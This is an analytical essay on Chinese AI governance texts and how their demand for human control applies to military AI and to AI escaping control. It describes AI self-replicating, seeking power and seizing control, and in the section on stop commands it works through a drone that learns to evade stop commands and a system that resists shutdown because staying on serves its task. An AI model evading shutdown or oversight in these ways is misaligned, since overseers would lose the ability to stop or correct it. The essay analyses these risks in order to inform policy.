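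Xi's formula goes back at least to September 2021, when the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee published ethical norms for the people and institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI. The Chinese text gives people the right to halt an AI system at any time (随时中止) and calls for AI to be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). CSET's translation of the committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) uses "terminate" for 中止, but the Chinese verb usually means to suspend or break off.

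Eleven weeks later, China presented its position paper on military AI to the CCW. Like the committee's norms, the paper called for human control and the ability to suspend a system at any time. It also repeated the norms' idea that humans are finally responsible (最终责任主体), their deference to "national or regional" ethics and their call for self-restraint in research. Given so many shared phrases, the diplomats probably consulted the norms. That might explain why the military paper has so little on jamming, since an enemy rarely tries to stop someone from switching off a civilian system such as a hospital's diagnostic program.

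The norms also treat control mainly as a right of the user, who may refuse an AI service, leave a conversation with it or halt the system. A patient who would rather see a doctor can use this right, but people whom a drone might attack cannot, because they are not its users.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on "R&D entities" (研发主体 in the Chinese text) to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is sensible because users can stop a system only if its developers have made that possible. A separate passage asks countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI but does not mention control.

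The same initiative urges developers to share AI technology under open-source terms, which makes their duty harder to carry out. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies, switch them off or prevent others from removing the safeguards. Open release has benefits, especially for poorer countries that could not train such a model themselves. But the developer can no longer ensure that the system always remains under human control, except in the sense that whoever runs a copy controls it.

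In September 2024, TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published a warning about AI escaping human control. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that AI could acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Neither the norms nor the initiative describes this risk. The framework puts it last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order.

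TC260 matched each risk with countermeasures. For AI that becomes uncontrollable, it recommended emergency controls on systems in key sectors such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These controls are far from adequate, because they would not stop an AI that had already copied itself to a server abroad.

TC260 went further in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. Tsinghua CISS quotes its warning that AI could make sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence and break free of human control (脱离人类控制), and its demand for strict precautions against loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's survival and development. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported another of the framework's warnings, about AI self-awareness.

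The new version also has better remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes an appendix in which TC260 asks for a human control system "at critical stages", so that people keep final authority over decisions. For extreme situations, TC260 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to existential risks one of the most important changes.

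These documents use 失控 ("loss of control") for other risks besides AI escaping human control. TC260 also applies the word to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that extremists might obtain from a model, even though the model would be following its user's instructions. The 2024 framework lists loss of control alongside performance degradation and interruptions as something that careless use or an outside attack could cause in a power grid or a self-driving car. Counting uses of the term would therefore exaggerate how much Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control.

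| Text | Who keeps control | AI escaping control | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Mainly users | Not described | Not mentioned |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Developers | Not described | Asks for prudence in military use |
| Safety framework, 2024 | Users in key sectors | A future risk, including self-replication | Non-experts might make weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons |
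| Safety framework 2.0, 2025 | People at "critical stages" | A possible threat to human survival | Extremists might obtain weapons knowledge |

China has also raised human control in the UN Security Council. In July 2023, according to AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), China's ambassador asked governments to prioritize safety and human control, and proposed that the Council study AI's impact in conflict. He also warned against letting the technology become a runaway horse, which is about as close as Chinese diplomats have come in that forum to describing loss of control. By September 2026 his successor, Fu Cong, was calling for humans always to have the final say in decisions, a position similar to the one TC260 had taken a year earlier.

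The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opens with the aim of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. China uses almost the same adjectives for military AI.

### Whether the civilian texts apply to the PLA

The norms, the initiative and the 2024 framework do not mention the PLA. The committee addressed its norms to "natural persons, legal persons, and other related institutions", with no exception for the armed forces, so read literally, they could cover a PLA laboratory. But the committee specified no penalties or means of enforcement, and the PLA takes its orders from the Central Military Commission.

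AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) classifies the framework as applying mainly to the private sector, though a second editor had not yet checked the entry. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event instead of at the UN a week later. They note that neither version is binding.

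The framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a paper written for Geneva, because its audience is domestic. A Geneva paper may be meant mostly to impress other governments, whereas TC260 has little to gain from warning Alibaba and Huawei, which helped to draft version 2.0, about a danger that no Chinese official takes seriously. However, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, cautions that many academic debates on AI governance seem to have limited influence on Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer add that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to remain so.

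The civilian rules could still reach the PLA through its suppliers. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology required companies, universities and other organisations to have an ethics committee review the AI they create and check that it did not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. China issued a final trial version in April 2026. A company that sells software to the PLA might have reviewed the underlying model, and might have built in an off switch to meet a civilian standard.

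The PLA could then remove the switch. It is unclear whether civilian requirements still apply once a model enters a classified project. If the model is open, the PLA's engineers can download the weights and change them without asking the company. These texts are best read as describing what civilian officials want from civilian AI. They may influence military software, but nobody could cite them as limits on it.

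### What the weapons papers say about AI that escapes

Two of the five characteristics in China's definition of an unacceptable weapon could also describe AI that has escaped control: nobody can terminate it, and it learns to do things "exceeding human expectations". TC260's 2025 warning about leaps in intelligence beyond expectations closely resembles the second. China included that characteristic in 2018, six years before TC260 wrote about AI seizing control, so some Chinese diplomats were evidently thinking about machines that surpass their makers.

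In 2022, China added that weapons with all five characteristics "clearly have anti-human characteristics". "Anti-human" is probably a translation of 反人类, the term Chinese lawyers use for crimes against humanity. If so, China was condemning the weapons' effects on people, not warning that machines would turn against humans, as the English might suggest.

The test on termination also differs from loss of control. A weapon meets the test if nobody can stop it once it starts, usually because its designers included no way to do so. A contact mine meets it, although mines raise no concern about machines taking over. In the cases that TC260 describes, people had control and then lost it because of what the system did. The two problems need different solutions. A treaty can require engineers to install a stop command, but it is much harder to require that the command still work on a system that has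 changed since they tested it.

Even a weapon that had escaped human control might fall outside China's proposed ban, for the same reason as the self-learning weapon that attacks only tanks. Another problem is that officials review a weapon's features before an army fields it, so a system that learns could pass the review and become impossible to predict a few months later.

China's 2021 paper on military AI comes closest to discussing loss of control when it warns of "serious harms or even disasters" for mankind from military applications of AI. The dangers that China goes on to describe come mostly from governments and soldiers, who seek absolute advantage, miscalculate, start wars and misuse weapons. China never describes a system that acts against the people in charge of it. It does ask that humans be able to suspend a system at any time, which would be a remedy for this danger, but it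 doesn't mention the danger itself, perhaps because ordinary malfunctions are reason enough to want that ability.

In its 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council's information office warns that "uncontrolled use of technologies" is increasing. It lists this with data theft, technological crimes and breaches of ethics, so the phrase refers to people using technology without rules rather than to loss of control over AI. The passage on keeping weapons under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" is more relevant because it would cover an AI that had stopped obeying, though it would also cover a lieutenant who fired without orders.

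That comparison suggests why the Party might see a single concern where a lawyer would see two. To the Party, a drone that doesn't follow orders and an AI model that escapes control might both be powerful systems acting outside the chain of command. Sheehan and Singer write that the 2025 framework reflects a fear that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". The draft ethics rules similarly put danger to human lives beside danger to the Party's social order, and the PLA already distrusts weapons that might weaken the Party's command over it.

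This is a plausible account of what the texts have in common, but a government could take loss of control in this sense very seriously and still be careless about whom it kills with weapons that remain under its control.

### When a stop command helps

Supporters of human control over weapons could argue that it also protects people against loss of control over AI. Weapons are among the worst things that an uncontrollable system could gain access to, so making sure that people can stop the weapons would limit the damage.

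The argument works in simple cases. Suppose a patrol drone keeps learning at sea and begins to follow fishing boats because they resemble smugglers' boats it has seen. Its operator notices and sends a stop command, and the drone returns to its ship. Engineers examine what it learned and restore an earlier version of the software. TC260 recommended in 2024 that developers of commercial AI be able to do the same. The stop command deals with the drone's behaviour whether one calls it a malfunction or a small loss of control.

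A shutdown button works only if someone notices the problem, the command reaches the system, the system obeys it, and stopping the system ends the danger. Jamming, a familiar military problem, can block the command. The other conditions can fail in ways that China's weapons papers do not address.

A system could learn to avoid being stopped without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train a drone's software on simulated attacks and give it one point for each attack it completes. To use invented numbers, the operator tries to call off 20 of every 100 attacks. In open country, all 20 stop commands get through and the software scores 80. If the drone approaches behind a ridge that blocks most radio signals, only 5 get through and it scores 95. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores higher, so the drone learns to evade the operator by flying behind ridges, even though it has no wish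 to escape and no concept of an operator.

The engineers could fix this by giving the drone the point even when the operator calls off the attack. Both routes would then score 100, so the ridge would offer no advantage. But the engineers would first have to realise why the drone chose routes with ridges, and they might reasonably have assumed it was avoiding enemy radar. On paper, the drone would meet China's demand for suspension, because its stop command works whenever the signal arrives. It would also not be an unacceptable weapon, since people have a way to terminate it.

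A more capable system might evade a stop command more deliberately. For a system that can plan, staying on is a useful step towards almost any task, because it cannot complete the task once someone switches it off. TC260's circuit breakers would address this better than a software command if they cut the power or disarm the warhead through a mechanism the software cannot access. They would work well on a missile or in a single data centre, but much less well once the system had copied itself elsewhere, a risk TC260 warned about in 2024.

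People may also fail to press the button because they trust the system. Over months, the officer with 300 targets may lose the ability to judge them without the software, and his commanders may lose the staff who used to check targets. By Li's definition, this would be a loss of control even though a person had approved every strike, because nobody could oversee the system effectively.

China's civilian guidance addresses reliance on AI better than its weapons papers do. In its 2024 framework, TC260 tells users in key sectors to avoid relying completely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. It also asks them to record when people reject the AI's decisions and to analyse the disagreements. China's 2021 and 2022 papers to the CCW contain no similar recommendations.

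A headquarters could adopt the advice immediately. If an officer rejected 12 targets in January and none in March, either the software had improved or he had stopped checking them, and his commander could find out which by adding a few known false targets to the list. This is one case where the same measure would address both concerns, protecting civilians from bad targeting and guarding against excessive trust in AI.

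Finally, a rule that every drone must have an operator would not prevent dangers that can begin outside weapons. For example, an AI agent built to manage a company's computers might copy itself across civilian networks and disrupt a power grid, or a model might help extremists make a pathogen.

Human control over weapons would still help a little in such a case. An escaped system that reached a military network and sent false orders to attack would have to deceive the people approving each strike, and they might notice that something was wrong. Weapons that act on digital orders without human approval would remove that obstacle. The Lima sentence offers similar protection, because to cause a nuclear launch, a system would have to mislead a leader instead of giving the command itself. This protection is limited, since false warnings from a compromised network might mislead the leader.

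Keeping people in control of weapons reduces the harm that some uncontrolled AI systems could do. It does much less to prevent loss of control, which depends mainly on how developers train, test and contain the systems. In a 2023 document about AI in general, China assigned developers the task of preventing it.

### Two readings of Xi's formula

Xi used two slightly different versions of the formula in 2026. In Washington in September, he spoke of ensuring that "the development of AI is always under human control", according to Mint. In Shenzhen in November, Global Times (2026) reported, he called on both countries to ensure that AI itself always remains under human control. Taken literally, the September version is weaker, because people could control the development of AI by deciding which models to train and still lose control of models they had already released. Translation may account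 for some of the difference.

One reading is that Xi was deliberately joining China's military and civilian policies. The history of the wording supports this reading. The formula appears in the 2021 norms and the 2023 initiative, and in the 2022 weapons paper China required acceptable autonomous weapons to be "always under human control". China's April 2025 submission to the UN on military AI cites the 2021 military paper and the 2023 initiative together. It also applies the initiative's proposals for risk-based testing, agile governance and tiered management to military use. Xi leads both the Party and the armed forces, so he has more authority than anyone else in China to apply one principle to military and civilian policy.

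If this reading is right, the civilian texts could supply details that the military papers lack. China has asked for tiered regulation of military AI since 2021 without naming any tiers. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by Europe's standards expert in China, lists five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where and how widely a system is used and how intelligent it is. A large swarm that chose its own targets in a city would presumably rank high on all three. Other delegations could ask China why the scale it recommends for civilian AI should not also apply to such a swarm.

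A sceptic could say Xi chose the phrase because it is broad enough to avoid commitments on either weapons or loss of control. The norms give the user a right to stop the system, the initiative gives the developer a duty, and the weapons papers require states to keep weapons under control. In his Shenzhen sentence, Xi asks two governments to communicate and coordinate, but he doesn't identify who must control which system or what they must be able to do, so it would be very hard to show that anyone had failed to comply.

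The phrase probably requires little of Trump, since he can hear it without objecting despite having dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Before the September meeting, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same, Mint reported. The phrase also lets China mention human control to the Americans without discussing its weapons, a subject it prefers to raise at the UN.

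The sceptical reading fits the Shenzhen sentence better, but the documents of the previous five years give more support to the other reading. Chinese officials have clearly used vocabulary from civilian AI when discussing military AI, and vice versa, and the April 2025 submission shows that they did so deliberately. They have not done the same with the more specific duties. No Chinese paper to the CCW proposes circuit breakers that the software cannot reach or records of rejected advice, and the 2023 initiative calls on militaries only to be prudent.

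The US–China channel for AI incidents will test whether Xi's formula connects human control of weapons with loss of control over AI in practice. For example, a PLA drone swarm could stop responding during an exercise near Taiwan and continue towards American ships. If Chinese officials accepted that the channel covered such emergencies as well as runaway civilian software, the formula would have had a practical effect. They would have to admit to a rival, within minutes, that the PLA had lost control of its own weapons.
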